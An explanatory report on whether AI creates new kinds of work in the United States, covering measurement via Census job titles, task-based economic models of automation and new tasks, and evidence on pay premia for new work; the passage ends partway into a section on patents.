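# Does AI create new kinds of work? Tasks, jobs and pay in the United States since 2015

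## What counts as new work, and what would show that AI creates it?

In labor economics, new work means paid tasks that nobody used to perform and the job titles that come with them. The US Census Bureau keeps a list of job titles and adds new ones once enough people report them. "Airplane engineer" was new in 1950, "conference planner" in 1990 and "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. Machines have been taking over human tasks since the Industrial Revolution, and many economists think new work is a large part of the reason people still have plenty to do.

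AI software now drafts contracts, writes code and answers customers, while American employers advertise jobs with titles that hardly anyone held in 2015. This has revived the debate over whether AI has created new work in the United States as well as taking work away, and how the gains compare with the losses. Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

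A task is one unit of work, such as drafting a contract or wiring a panel. A job is a bundle of tasks, and an occupation is a category of jobs with similar tasks. The federal government lists occupations in an official classification. A technology seldom takes over a whole occupation at once. More often, it takes over some of a job's tasks and leaves the worker with the rest, perhaps along with a few new ones.

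Suppose a software company hires an AI engineer, someone who builds products on top of models like the one behind ChatGPT. The title is new, and so is much of the work, such as testing whether a model's answers are reliable. A law firm hires nobody, but its paralegals now spend part of the day checking drafts that an AI model wrote, which is a new task under an old title. A contractor hires an extra electrician to wire a data center. The data center is being built because of AI, but the electrician does what electricians did before, so this is more work of an existing kind.

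Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, make the same distinction, defining new work as novel tasks that demand human labor. Because tasks are hard to observe across a whole economy, they instead count people whose job title joined the Census Bureau's list after a given date. This count may one day include AI engineers, but it will miss new tasks done under old titles such as paralegal. It can also treat old work as new, since an employer can rename a data scientist "AI engineer" without changing what that person does. Some new titles, such as "wind turbine erector", came from technology, but others, such as "drama therapist", did not. Autor and colleagues had a language model sort the new titles, and it linked a little over half of them to technology.

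### Work, employment and pay

Public debate about AI and jobs tends to mix up three questions: whether new kinds of work appear, whether total employment rises or falls, and whether pay rises or falls. Any combination of answers is possible. If a publisher hires two AI editors and lays off ten copy editors, new work has appeared and employment at the firm has fallen by eight. Average pay there may well have risen, simply because the people who left earned less than those who stayed.

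Employment and pay can move in opposite directions even when no new job titles appear. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two clerical occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. The number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

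Autor and Thompson attribute the clerks' different outcomes to which tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes training, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding part of their work, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and shelving, which almost anyone can do. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may instead have become so productive that employers needed fewer of them. Either way, inventory clerks fared better in headcount and accounting clerks in pay, so looking at only one measure would be misleading.

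### Gross, net and "compared with what?"

Gross job creation is the number of jobs that employers add, and net job creation is what remains after subtracting the jobs they cut. Goldman Sachs economists count 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. They also estimate that construction work linked to data centers has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the general trend in construction since 2022. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because the figures cover different periods, and one counts layoffs while the other estimates growth above a trend.

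The subtraction is meaningless, for reasons Lichtenberg (2026) gives in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The layoff figure covers only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The construction figure is an estimated gap between actual employment and a trend, not a headcount, and the work ends when the building is done. In the same week, the government reported that US payrolls had fallen by 6,000 in November 2026. That is a true net figure, but it mixes the effects of AI with everything else that affected the economy that month.

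Openings and employment also differ in timing: a count of openings covers a period, while a count of people employed refers to a date. A company that keeps losing its AI engineer and advertises the post every three months will publish four openings in a year but employ one engineer. A single advertisement may also fill twenty posts or none. A headline about "100,000 AI jobs" may refer to either count.

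The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without AI. Employers cut back hiring in many white-collar occupations around 2022, and ChatGPT appeared in November of that year. But the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. An analysis from Brookings, the Washington research institute, adds that remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers could also explain differences between the occupations AI can affect and the others.

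The same caution applies to the gains. Without language models, the AI engineer would probably have found work as a software engineer, and the electrician might have wired a hospital. Researchers try to estimate the difference AI makes by using a comparison group, which may be occupations in which AI is of little use, firms that have not adopted it, or the same occupation a few years earlier. Each comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI, and many disputes in this field are about whether that is true.

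Another way to measure AI's effect on jobs is to ask employers, as the Census Bureau did between November 2025 and February 2026. Asked how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% of businesses reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). These are percentages of firms, not workers, so a shop with five employees counts as much as a company with 50,000. The answers also depend on each manager's guess about what employment would have been without AI. Executives have a motive to attribute layoffs to AI because, as the Brookings analysis points out, that looks better than admitting they hired too many people.

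To show that AI creates new work, a researcher has to find people who earn a living from tasks that did not exist before and trace those tasks to AI. Showing that AI adds to employment also requires evidence that fewer people would have had jobs without it. No single data source covers all of this.

### The data

The broadest data on new work come from the Census Bureau's ten-yearly census and its American Community Survey, a large annual survey of households. People describe their job in their own words, and the Bureau matches each description to an occupation code using its Alphabetical Index of Industries and Occupations (the Census title index). Researchers date new work by the edition of the index in which a title first appears. The sample is representative, and the data include pay, age and schooling. The index was last updated in 2018, which is a major drawback for studying AI because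 titles that have emerged since then cannot be counted as new.

The public files from these surveys also contain only the codes, so earlier researchers had to estimate how many people did new work. If 10 of the 200 titles under a code were new, they assumed that 5% of its workers did new work. Autor and colleagues obtained the confidential written answers for 2011–2023 and counted these workers directly. They found that fewer than one in five workers had a job title introduced since 1970, compared with about one in three under the old method.

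Researchers track monthly employment and unemployment with the Current Population Survey, which also samples households. Its sample is too small to follow narrow groups, such as software developers in their early twenties.

The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the government's official list of occupations, and O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks and skills of each one. O\*NET is the natural place to look for the paralegal's new duty, but both sources change only when officials revise them. Until then, a job that fits no category goes into the nearest existing one. Editions are also hard to compare, because Autor and Thompson found that O\*NET and its 1977 predecessor almost never describe the same task in the same words. They converted each description into a set of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar numbers, and counted a 2018 task as added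 if no 1977 task was close to it.

Job postings show changes much faster. Lightcast, a company that gathers vacancies from across the web, and Indeed, a job site, hold the text of millions of advertisements, and a new title or requirement can appear there within days. But a posting records what an employer asks for and doesn't prove that anyone got the job, and employers who recruit by word of mouth are missing from the data.

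Online profiles and résumés, such as those on LinkedIn, record the titles people give themselves and their moves between jobs. Office workers post them more often than electricians do, and nobody checks whether a self-described AI engineer does anything that programmers did not already do.

Payroll records count people who drew a wage. The best known come from ADP, which runs payroll for a large number of US employers and records workers' age and occupation in detail. Its customers are not a random sample of employers. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reproduces the much-discussed ADP series on young workers. That series uses a five-year balanced sample, meaning it includes only firms that were in the data throughout. This keeps customers who come and go from distorting the trend, but it also excludes any company founded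 in 2023, and start-ups are where one would expect to find many of the newest job titles.

### AI exposure

None of these sources records what AI did in a given job. Researchers usually rely instead on an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist or, in some versions, how much of it people already use AI for. Some studies use ratings from human judges and others use ratings from language models, and the resulting rankings do not entirely agree. The Brookings analysis separates potential exposure from actual usage, and several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current usage.

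Most exposure scores combine automation, in which AI does a task in a person's place, with complementary use, in which it helps a person do the task. Employers may respond to these in opposite ways, so a high score does not mean that a job is in danger. The scores also exist only for occupations already on the official list. A study that compares more and less exposed occupations may detect losses among customer service agents, for example, but it cannot count any AI engineers separately because its data group them into older occupations.

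### Two periods, and how many firms use AI now

Two rather different technologies have been called AI since 2015. Around that year, companies began adopting predictive machine learning, programs that learn from past data to classify or forecast, for example to flag card payments that look fraudulent or predict which machine part will fail. Firms generally needed specialists to build a separate system for each purpose. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or images, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and office workers could use it without a specialist's help. AI agents, which carry out multi-step work by calling software tools, have been spreading since late 2025. Evidence from the predictive period may be a poor guide to the generative one, and the Census title index comes entirely from the predictive period.

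The standard measure of AI use by US firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to some 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In the latest reading, which Goldman Sachs cited on December 1, 2026, 25.0% of US establishments used AI. The first reading, in September 2023, was 3.7%, but the two are not directly comparable because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped from about 10% to about 18%.

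The question's wording changed again on October 19, 2026, because of an executive order. It now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI" and includes a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). After the change, 13.9% of businesses said they did not know whether they used it (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 2026). That share has risen, but nobody has established that the new name is the cause.

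AI use is also very uneven. In early May 2026, 19.8% of firms nationally used AI, compared with 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Because large firms adopt AI more readily than small ones, the share of firms using it understates how many people work somewhere that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Allen (2026) puts the share of people using generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025, which probably includes many whose employers hadn't adopted it.

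## How can a technology that takes over tasks also create work?

Economists usually answer this question with a model from *The Race between Man and Machine*, a 2018 article by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In older models, firms can swap a little labor for a little capital (machines, buildings, software) anywhere in production. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead divide production into tasks, and machines can fully replace people in some tasks but not at all in others.

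### The task model

The economy produces its output by completing a range of tasks. These can be ranked from those that suit machines best, at the bottom, to those that suit people best, at the top. Machines do the tasks below a threshold in this ranking, and people do the rest.

Automation raises the threshold, so machines take over the lowest tasks people were doing. Innovation can also add new tasks at the top, such as testing whether a language model's answers are reliable. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in new tasks at first.

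To get from tasks to wages, the simplest version of the model assumes that the economy spends the same amount on every task. If a machine makes a task cheaper, buyers use more of it, just enough to leave total spending on it unchanged. Workers receive whatever the economy spends on the tasks they do, so

wage bill = labor's share of tasks × output

In symbols, W × L = (N − I) × Y, where W is the average wage, L is the number of workers and Y is output. Tasks run from N − 1 to N, and machines do those below the threshold I. The range always has length one because each new task at the top replaces an outdated one at the bottom, so N − I is the fraction of tasks that people do.

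A new technology can change the wage bill in three ways. When machines take over tasks, labor's share of tasks shrinks (the displacement effect). When machines do those tasks more cheaply, output grows and the economy needs more of the work that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks for people raise labor's share of tasks again (the reinstatement effect). According to *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), new tasks always raise both the demand for labor and the labor share, the fraction of income that goes to workers. Automation always lowers the labor share, but it raises the demand for labor only if the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect.

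### A worked example

Suppose people do 60 of an economy's 100 tasks and output is 100, so the wage bill is 60. AI then takes over ten of their tasks. The last column of the table shows the output needed to bring the wage bill back to 60.

| Case | Tasks people do | Labor share | Output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 of 100 | 60% | 100 |
| AI takes ten tasks | 50 of 100 | 50% | 120 |
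| AI takes ten tasks, and people get ten new ones | 60 of 110 | 54.5% | 110 |
| AI takes ten tasks and the ten new ones too | 50 of 110 | 45.5% | 132 |

Without new tasks, output has to grow by 20% to bring the wage bill back to where it started. That is a large gain to get from a technology that took over only a tenth of the tasks. If nothing else changed, the same spending would buy 20% more output only if AI did those ten tasks for about a sixth of what people cost. If AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces and output rises by 5%, the wage bill falls to 52.5. In that case AI would be what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so technology", good enough for firms to adopt but not good enough to make the economy much richer.

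Ten new tasks cut the necessary growth in half, to 10%. Bringing the labor share back to 60% would take 25 new tasks, because the list of tasks is now longer. People would then do 75 of 125. In the 2018 article's version, new tasks replace old ones, so ten would be enough if they replaced tasks that machines did. People would again do 60 of 100.

The formula gives only the product of employment and average pay, so a wage bill of 60 may mean more workers at lower pay or fewer workers at higher pay.

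### Why firms would create new tasks

The example doesn't explain where the ten new tasks come from. *The Race between man and machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2018), a short research brief on the article, argues that automation itself makes new tasks more likely. Automation raises productivity by more than it raises wages, so labor becomes cheaper relative to what it can produce. Companies then have more reason to invent products and processes that use people, and less reason to automate the next task.

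If this force is strong enough, automation and new tasks keep pace with each other, and the labor share settles at a stable level. But Acemoglu and Restrepo say it is not guaranteed to be strong enough. In their 2018 article, firms end up automating every task if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run.

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the simulated labor share dips while AI spreads through the economy, then settles at about 60% if new tasks balance automation and about 40% if no new tasks appear. The settings are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts.

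### Other routes to more work

AI can increase the demand for workers without creating new tasks, most simply by making a service cheap enough that customers buy more of it. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 to review a lease, which takes ten hours at $100 an hour. With AI, the review takes four hours of a lawyer's time and $100 of software, and the firm cuts its price to $500. If clients order twice as many reviews, the firm needs eight hours of work for every ten it needed before. The lawyers have more work than before only if orders rise to more than two and a half times the old number.

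Much therefore depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. A company with only a few leases won't order more reviews when the price falls. It will spend the savings on something else, which creates demand for workers in another industry.

Firms that adopt AI may also grow by winning customers from firms that don't. The adopters then hire more people, but their rivals used to do some of that work. Comparing the two groups can therefore make AI seem to increase employment even if the industry as a whole employs fewer people.

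Finally, somebody has to build the technology, which takes chip technicians and programmers as well as the electricians who wire data centers.

All these routes can raise the wage bill by raising output, but labor's share of tasks stays where automation left it. If the law firm's orders triple, its lawyers work 12 hours for every ten they worked before and earn more in total. But wages now make up $400 of each $500 review, or 80% of the price, where they used to make up all of it. In the simple model, only new tasks for people can raise wages' share of the price again.

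This conclusion depends on the assumption of equal spending. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, making some cheaper shifts spending toward those that remain expensive, which are often the ones people do. A hospital that saves on paperwork, for example, may spend a growing part of its budget on nurses. Labor's share of income can then recover somewhat without new tasks. It can also recover if consumers move their spending to industries that use a lot of labor. In a more general model, new tasks are the most direct way to restore the labor share, but not the only one.

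### Why new work pays

The formula treats all human tasks alike, so a new task is worth exactly as much as an old one. Autor and colleagues argue instead that expertise earns money only if it is both necessary and scarce. Great skill at an obscure hobby is scarce, but nobody needs it. Plenty of useful work pays badly because almost anyone can do it.

New work tends to meet both conditions. A fair number of people hold each title on the Census list, so somebody must be paying for what they do. And few people have had time to learn work that is new. Autor and colleagues expect this scarcity to be temporary, because other workers see the higher pay, learn the skill and eventually bring the pay down. How long this takes depends on how hard the skill is to learn.

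Their American data fit this account. For 2011–2023, they compare people whose job title was added to the Census list after 1970 with similar people in older jobs, within the same detailed occupation, industry and county. Those in new work earn 1.8 log points (about 1.8 percent) more. The premium is 3.8 log points for titles linked to technology and 1.0 for the others.

The newest job titles pay best. Workers whose titles appeared between 2000 and 2018 earn 4.72 log points more than workers in jobs that already existed in 1970. The premium is 1.57 log points for titles from the 1980s and 1990s, and slightly negative, at −0.82, for titles from the 1970s. Among the newest titles, the premium is 9.13 log points for those linked to technology and 3.03 for the others.

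All these wages come from the same years, so they don't show how pay for a job title changes as the title ages. Recent new work may be better work, and titles from the 1970s may never have paid much extra. Autor and colleagues find that the premium is smaller for older titles both in technology-linked work and in other new work, and argue that it would be odd for recent titles to be intrinsically better in both. This makes it more likely that the premium fades as titles age, but doesn't prove it.

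Another worry is that ambitious or talented people choose new work and would have earned more anyway. To test this, Autor and colleagues followed workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. People who did new work in 1940 earned about 1.0 log point more in 1950 than otherwise similar people, whether or not they were still doing new work. This suggests that they had learned something of lasting value, but they may also have been more able to begin with.

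If this account is right, new work helps workers in two ways. It gives them a larger share of the tasks, and it gives some of them a skill that few others have, which earns them extra pay until the skill spreads. Autor and colleagues conclude that maintaining labor's share of income requires a continual supply of new specialties and people trained for them.

### The "lump of labor" dispute

The standard reply to the fear that machines will use up all the work is that higher productivity makes people richer, richer people buy more, and producing what they buy takes more work. Critics often attribute this fear to the "lump of labor" fallacy, a phrase the British economist David Schloss coined in 1891 for the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go round.

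Autor and colleagues point out that this reply is weaker than it sounds, because demand for labor keeps pace with productivity only if the labor share is constant. If output doubles while the labor share falls from 60% to 30%, the wage bill does not grow. Economists could take a constant share for granted through much of the twentieth century. Since the early 2000s, it has fallen by about 6 percentage points in the United States, a tenth of its earlier level.

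The worry therefore holds even if the amount of work isn't fixed, as long as machines become the cheaper way to do a growing part of it. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared workers to the horses that tractors replaced on farms. Farm output kept growing after the tractor arrived, but farmers no longer needed horses to produce it.

Autor and colleagues point out that if automation had continued without any new tasks, labor's share of income would have mostly fallen and people would have crowded into an ever narrower set of activities. Instead, the share has both risen and fallen over the decades, and the variety of jobs has grown. New work can explain both facts, which is good evidence that it has offset automation in the past. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the model assumes that people will do the new tasks.

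### Could machines take the new tasks too?

The economist Daniel Susskind has for years disputed the assumption that people will necessarily be best placed to do the additional work that technology creates. In an interview with HRM Online, an Australian trade magazine, he accepts that technology increases the total amount of work, but calls this assumption the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". Satellite navigation, for example, makes human drivers better today, but it will make driverless cars better once there are no human drivers to help.

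The last row of the table above shows the case where AI takes the ten new tasks as well as the ten old ones. People then do 50 of 110 tasks, and output must reach 132 to restore the wage bill. Workers are in a worse position than they would have been without the new tasks, because a larger share of the economy's spending goes to machines.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind uses the term "task encroachment" for the general process in which machines gradually and unpredictably, but relentlessly, take on more of what people do. Susskind warns against trying to specify which tasks machines will never manage. Economists once thought that computers could do only routine tasks, those that follow explicit rules, but that boundary no longer holds. Past mistakes about the limits of machines don't show that there are none, though, and encroachment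 is more a starting assumption of Susskind's argument than a result.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason why new tasks might not be safe from automation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task humans can. Korinek and Suh break work down into small "atomistic" tasks that never change, and treat new jobs as new combinations of them. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what output you want, writing an instruction, reading the result, judging it and deciding whether to try again. People did all of this long before generative AI existed. If a machine can do every piece, including keeping track of the plan, it can do the new job as soon as the job exists.

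In Korinek and Suh's model, the outcome for workers depends on how complex the pieces of work are, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing advances, machines can do ever more complex pieces. If there is no upper limit to the complexity of human work, and enough of it is very complex, there will always be enough for people to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, perhaps because the human brain has finite capacity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

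Wages can fall well before that. Workers who lose their tasks move to the remaining ones, which still pay well while labor there is scarce. Eventually, so many workers have moved that some have to do work machines can also do, for what the machines would cost. More investment in machines helps, because each additional machine increases the need for tasks that only people can do. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

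Korinek and Suh simulate several versions of this race. When a constant fraction of tasks becomes automatable in each period, wages grow forever at about the pace rich countries have seen over the past century. When machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows around ten times as fast but wages collapse. In a mixed case, AI quickly takes over much office work and then slows down at the harder tasks, and wages collapse at first but recover once enough capital has built up. In the more recent version of the paper's summary, Korinek and Suh write that there is always enough work for people if automation is slow enough.

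Restrepo, one of the two economists who built the original model, presents a different one in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. The new model assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. It divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts or hospitality, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

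Bottleneck work, meaning tasks that can hold back growth, can't depend on people alone, because their number is roughly fixed and the economy would soon need more of this work than they could supply. Machines therefore end up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. The same applies to new tasks, so AI will do any that hold back growth, and the rest can't support ever-rising pay.

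People still earn wages in this world because computing costs money. If it takes $40 of computing to reproduce an hour of a nurse's work, a hospital would pay a nurse at most $40 an hour, since above that it could use the machine instead. This cap doesn't rise with output, and as computing power grows, labor's share of income falls toward zero.

### Replies and remaining disagreements

Restrepo argues that in a competitive economy, workers as a whole would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things as they had before, they would earn their old wages, so firms have to offer workers overall at least as much. People with particular skills can still earn less.

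Korinek and Suh start from similar premises but predict that wages will collapse, mainly because they make a different assumption about what workers start with. In Restrepo's proof, the economy before AI has no computing, and workers can produce with their labor alone. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers already have machinery that makes them more productive, and their pay is high because labor is scarce relative to the machinery. If these workers set up a zone without AI, they would have to compete with the AI economy for machinery. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument doesn't hold when production needs other scarce resources, such as land or energy, though AI may help expand the supply of those too.

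Another reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that a country can gain by specializing even if its trading partner is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft 40 contracts or answer 200 calls a day, and a person can draft two contracts or answer 100 calls. To answer 100 calls, the system would give up 20 contracts, while the person would give up only two. As long as there are too few AI systems to do all the work, the person should answer the phone. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how firms combine people and AI, also finds that people can stay employed even when AI is more productive at every task, because relative prices determine who does what.

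But in the same model, teams of AI systems can cut costs through scale without getting better at any single task, which can make people the more expensive choice. Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how much the person on the phone will earn. If computing becomes plentiful, that wage falls to the cost of running another AI system on the phones. Restrepo and the defenders of comparative advantage thus agree that people can go on working, but how much they will be paid remains an open question.

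People may also prefer that humans do some kinds of work. Susskind's essay lists this preference, along with moral judgments and comparative advantage, among the things that could leave work for humans. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, if society chooses to reserve enough "nostalgic" jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges. Restrepo doubts that the preference will hold where results matter, since few parents would refuse a much better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

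Restrepo's predictions could be a long way off. In *Discussion*, a published comment on his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise its economic definition of AGI but say its predictions are about a world with abundant computing. While computing is scarce, firms automate a task only when that is worth the computing it uses, and in Restrepo's model total wages rise smoothly during the transition. If computing is plentiful and automation is limited by algorithms, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do may then earn large wage premiums, which vanish once AI can do the last of those tasks.

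This makes high pay in AI-related jobs hard to interpret. Autor and colleagues would expect pay to be high while few people have the new skills, and to fall as more people learn them. In Restrepo's model, pay is high because machines cannot yet do the work, and the high pay ends when they can. Wage data would look the same under both explanations for a few years, but workers who learned the skill would have a lasting occupation only in the first case.

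## How much new work did earlier technologies create?

The best-known estimate is that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its index since 1940. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) made this estimate in *New Frontiers* by comparing successive editions of the index. It is probably too high, because they had no direct way to count the people holding each title. It also covers titles of every origin, including "sommelier", which was added in 2010 and has little to do with new technology.

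### How a title gets into the index

The index holds about 35,000 occupation titles. When the Bureau's coders keep finding a job that fits none of them, they tell their managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910, but the Bureau did not add "Airplane designer" to the index until 1950.

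A title's date therefore shows when a job became common, which may be long after somebody first did it. Some counselors specialized in mental health before the title "Mental-health counselor" appeared in 1970. To see how late the index adds titles, Autor and colleagues looked them up in Google's collection of digitized books. The typical new title entered the index in the decade when books used it most, or in the decade before.

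The Bureau doesn't mark which titles are new, so researchers compare each edition with the previous one and discard titles that only reword existing titles. "Software applications developer" didn't count as new because "Software developer" was already listed. "Technician, fingernail", added in 2000, did count. People had long painted nails, but by then enough of them did it for a living to make it a trade. Much new work likewise consists of old activities that have become occupations of their own.

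The index has two other weaknesses. The Bureau rarely removes titles, so the index can't measure how much work has disappeared. The Bureau also added few titles in 1990 and 2010, probably because its staff had other priorities.

### From titles to people

The rule that counts 5% of an occupation's workers as doing new work if 10 of its 200 job titles are new comes from the economist Jeffrey Lin of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (Lin, 2011) used it to study which cities adapt fastest to new technology. In the working-paper version, Lin (2009) estimated that 8.5% of workers in 1980 did work that official lists had not included in 1965. The estimate was 8.2% for 1990, counting titles added since 1977, and 4.4% for 2000, counting titles added since 1990. Because the periods differ in length and the last estimate uses a different list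 of titles, the drop doesn't show that new work was becoming less common.

The rule assumes that workers are spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. Lin tested this with a 1971 survey for which officials had coded people's jobs in unusual detail. Occupations with a larger share of new titles also had a larger share of workers in those titles, and the two shares matched fairly closely. But the test was limited because fewer than a third of the titles on the official list appeared in the survey.

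Autor and colleagues ran a much larger study in 2026, using the written answers of 18.4 million workers. Their program matched each answer to the title under the same occupation code that was closest to it, based on shared three-letter strings. If the closest title was new but the match was poor, they counted the person as doing old work. They found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had titles introduced since 1970, compared with 32.8% under Lin's rule.

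The size of the error varies a great deal between groups of occupations:

| Occupation group | Titles that are new since 1970 | Workers who hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 44.9% | 7.3% |
| Construction | 38.9% | 16.0% |
| Professionals | 33.0% | 18.3% |
| Clerical and administrative | 31.9% | 15.4% |
| Managers | 29.8% | 20.9% |
| Production | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Technicians | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Health services | 43.0% | 53.7% |
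| All occupations | 32.8% | 18.3% |

In sales, the Bureau has added many specialized titles that few people use. In health services, a low-paid group, more than half of workers have a title introduced since 1970, and the rule underestimates this share.

The 60% estimate for titles added since 1940 relies on the same rule. If it were inflated in the same proportion, the true share would be about a third. The error is probably smaller, since titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had much longer to attract workers. Autor and colleagues couldn't recount the older titles directly because the Bureau changed its occupation codes too much between 1970 and 1980. Their count is also probably somewhat low, since they treated doubtful matches as old work.

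Technology accounts for only part of this. A little over half of the new titles are linked to technology, but these have fewer workers on average than the rest. The technology-linked titles created over five decades, a period that brought the personal computer and the internet, employed 6.0% of workers in 2011–2023, a third of everyone in new work. This leaves out new tasks that people do under old titles, which may well be the larger part of new work.

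### Who does new work

In 1950, more than four in ten people in new work had production or clerical jobs, which paid roughly average wages. In 2011–2023, more than four in ten were professionals or managers, the two best-paid groups. Autor and colleagues date the change to around 1980. Before then, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, but afterwards it became scarce in the middle of the pay scale.

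Among college graduates, new professional jobs made up for the whole decline in new middle-paid ones. Among people with a high school education or less, new work in low-paid personal and health services made up for most of the decline. The middle of the American job market thus shrank both because machines took over existing jobs and because fewer new kinds of job appeared to replace them.

More educated workers are more likely to do new work, even among people in the same occupation, industry and county. In the 2026 study, workers with an advanced degree are 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than high school graduates, a sizable gap when the average is 18.3%, and those with a bachelor's degree are 1.6 points more likely. People under 30 are the most likely to do new work, and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. Women are about one point more likely to do it than men,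 and the self-employed are three points less likely than employees.

New work is also more common in cities. Lin found that it appeared most often in places that already had many college graduates and a wide variety of industries. In 2000, Washington, the San Francisco Bay Area, Raleigh-Durham and Austin had the highest shares of new work.

### How much more new work pays

Without any adjustment, people in new work earn 15.6 log points more than people in older jobs, or about 17%. With the full set of controls, the gap falls to the 1.8 log points mentioned in the previous section. The table shows how the gap shrinks as Autor and colleagues compare increasingly similar people.

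| Comparison, 2011–2023 (log points) | All new work | Technology-linked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers in the same year | 15.6 | 45.1 | 1.3 |
| In the same detailed occupation | 2.7 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Also similar in age, schooling and background | 2.5 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Also in the same industry and county | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

Most of the raw pay gap disappears in comparisons of people within the same occupation, because new titles, especially technology-linked ones, are concentrated in occupations that pay well anyway.

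Which row to use depends on the question. The last row shows roughly how much more a person earns than a similar colleague with an older title, but leaves out any benefit from the growth of a whole well-paid occupation. In the 2000 list, for example, 29 of the 30 titles for network systems and data communication analysts were new, so comparing people within that occupation would show almost nothing about the value of having such jobs at all. Lin compared people across occupations instead and found a premium of more than 30 log points in 1990 and 2000, though some of that surely reflects the kind of people who went into computing.

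The controls also affect how older and newer titles compare. With all of them in place, newer titles pay more than older ones, which is the evidence that the premium fades as more people learn the skill. Without controls, the order is reversed. Workers with titles from the 1970s earn 18.0 log points more than those in jobs that existed in 1970, and workers with the newest titles earn 14.1 log points more. Occupations that gained many new titles in the 1970s still pay well, but the advantage of people with those titles over others in the same occupation has faded. Autor and colleagues can't tell whether it faded because more people learned the skills or because employers stopped needing them.

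### Do better workers choose new work?

People in new kinds of work may earn more because able and ambitious people choose it, and they would have earned more anyway. Autor and colleagues reply that it would be odd for people with high earning potential to keep turning up in new job titles if those titles paid nothing extra. This isn't very persuasive, because employers may give new specialties to their best people, and ambitious people may enjoy doing something new.

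Their better evidence comes from workers they followed from 1940 to 1950. After they also adjusted for each person's 1940 earnings, people in new work in 1950 still earned 3.4 log points more than others. Pay in 1940 ought to reflect much of a person's ability, so this suggests that ability isn't the whole explanation. The lasting benefit of having done new work ten years earlier is less certain, as it falls from 1.0 to 0.7 log points and is then barely distinguishable from zero.

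The sample has weaknesses too. The records link only about 35% of workers across the two censuses, and they miss many women because the matching relies on last names. The premium for current new work is also nearly twice as large in this sample as among workers in general, which suggests that the sample is not typical. Autor and colleagues conclude only provisionally that people learn something valuable in new work.

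### Inventions that add work and inventions that remove it

Counting job titles doesn't show where they come from, so Autor and colleagues used the text of every US patent for an invention issued between 1920 and 2018. They wanted to separate augmenting inventions, which improve or extend what an occupation produces, from automating ones, which do the work in a person's place.

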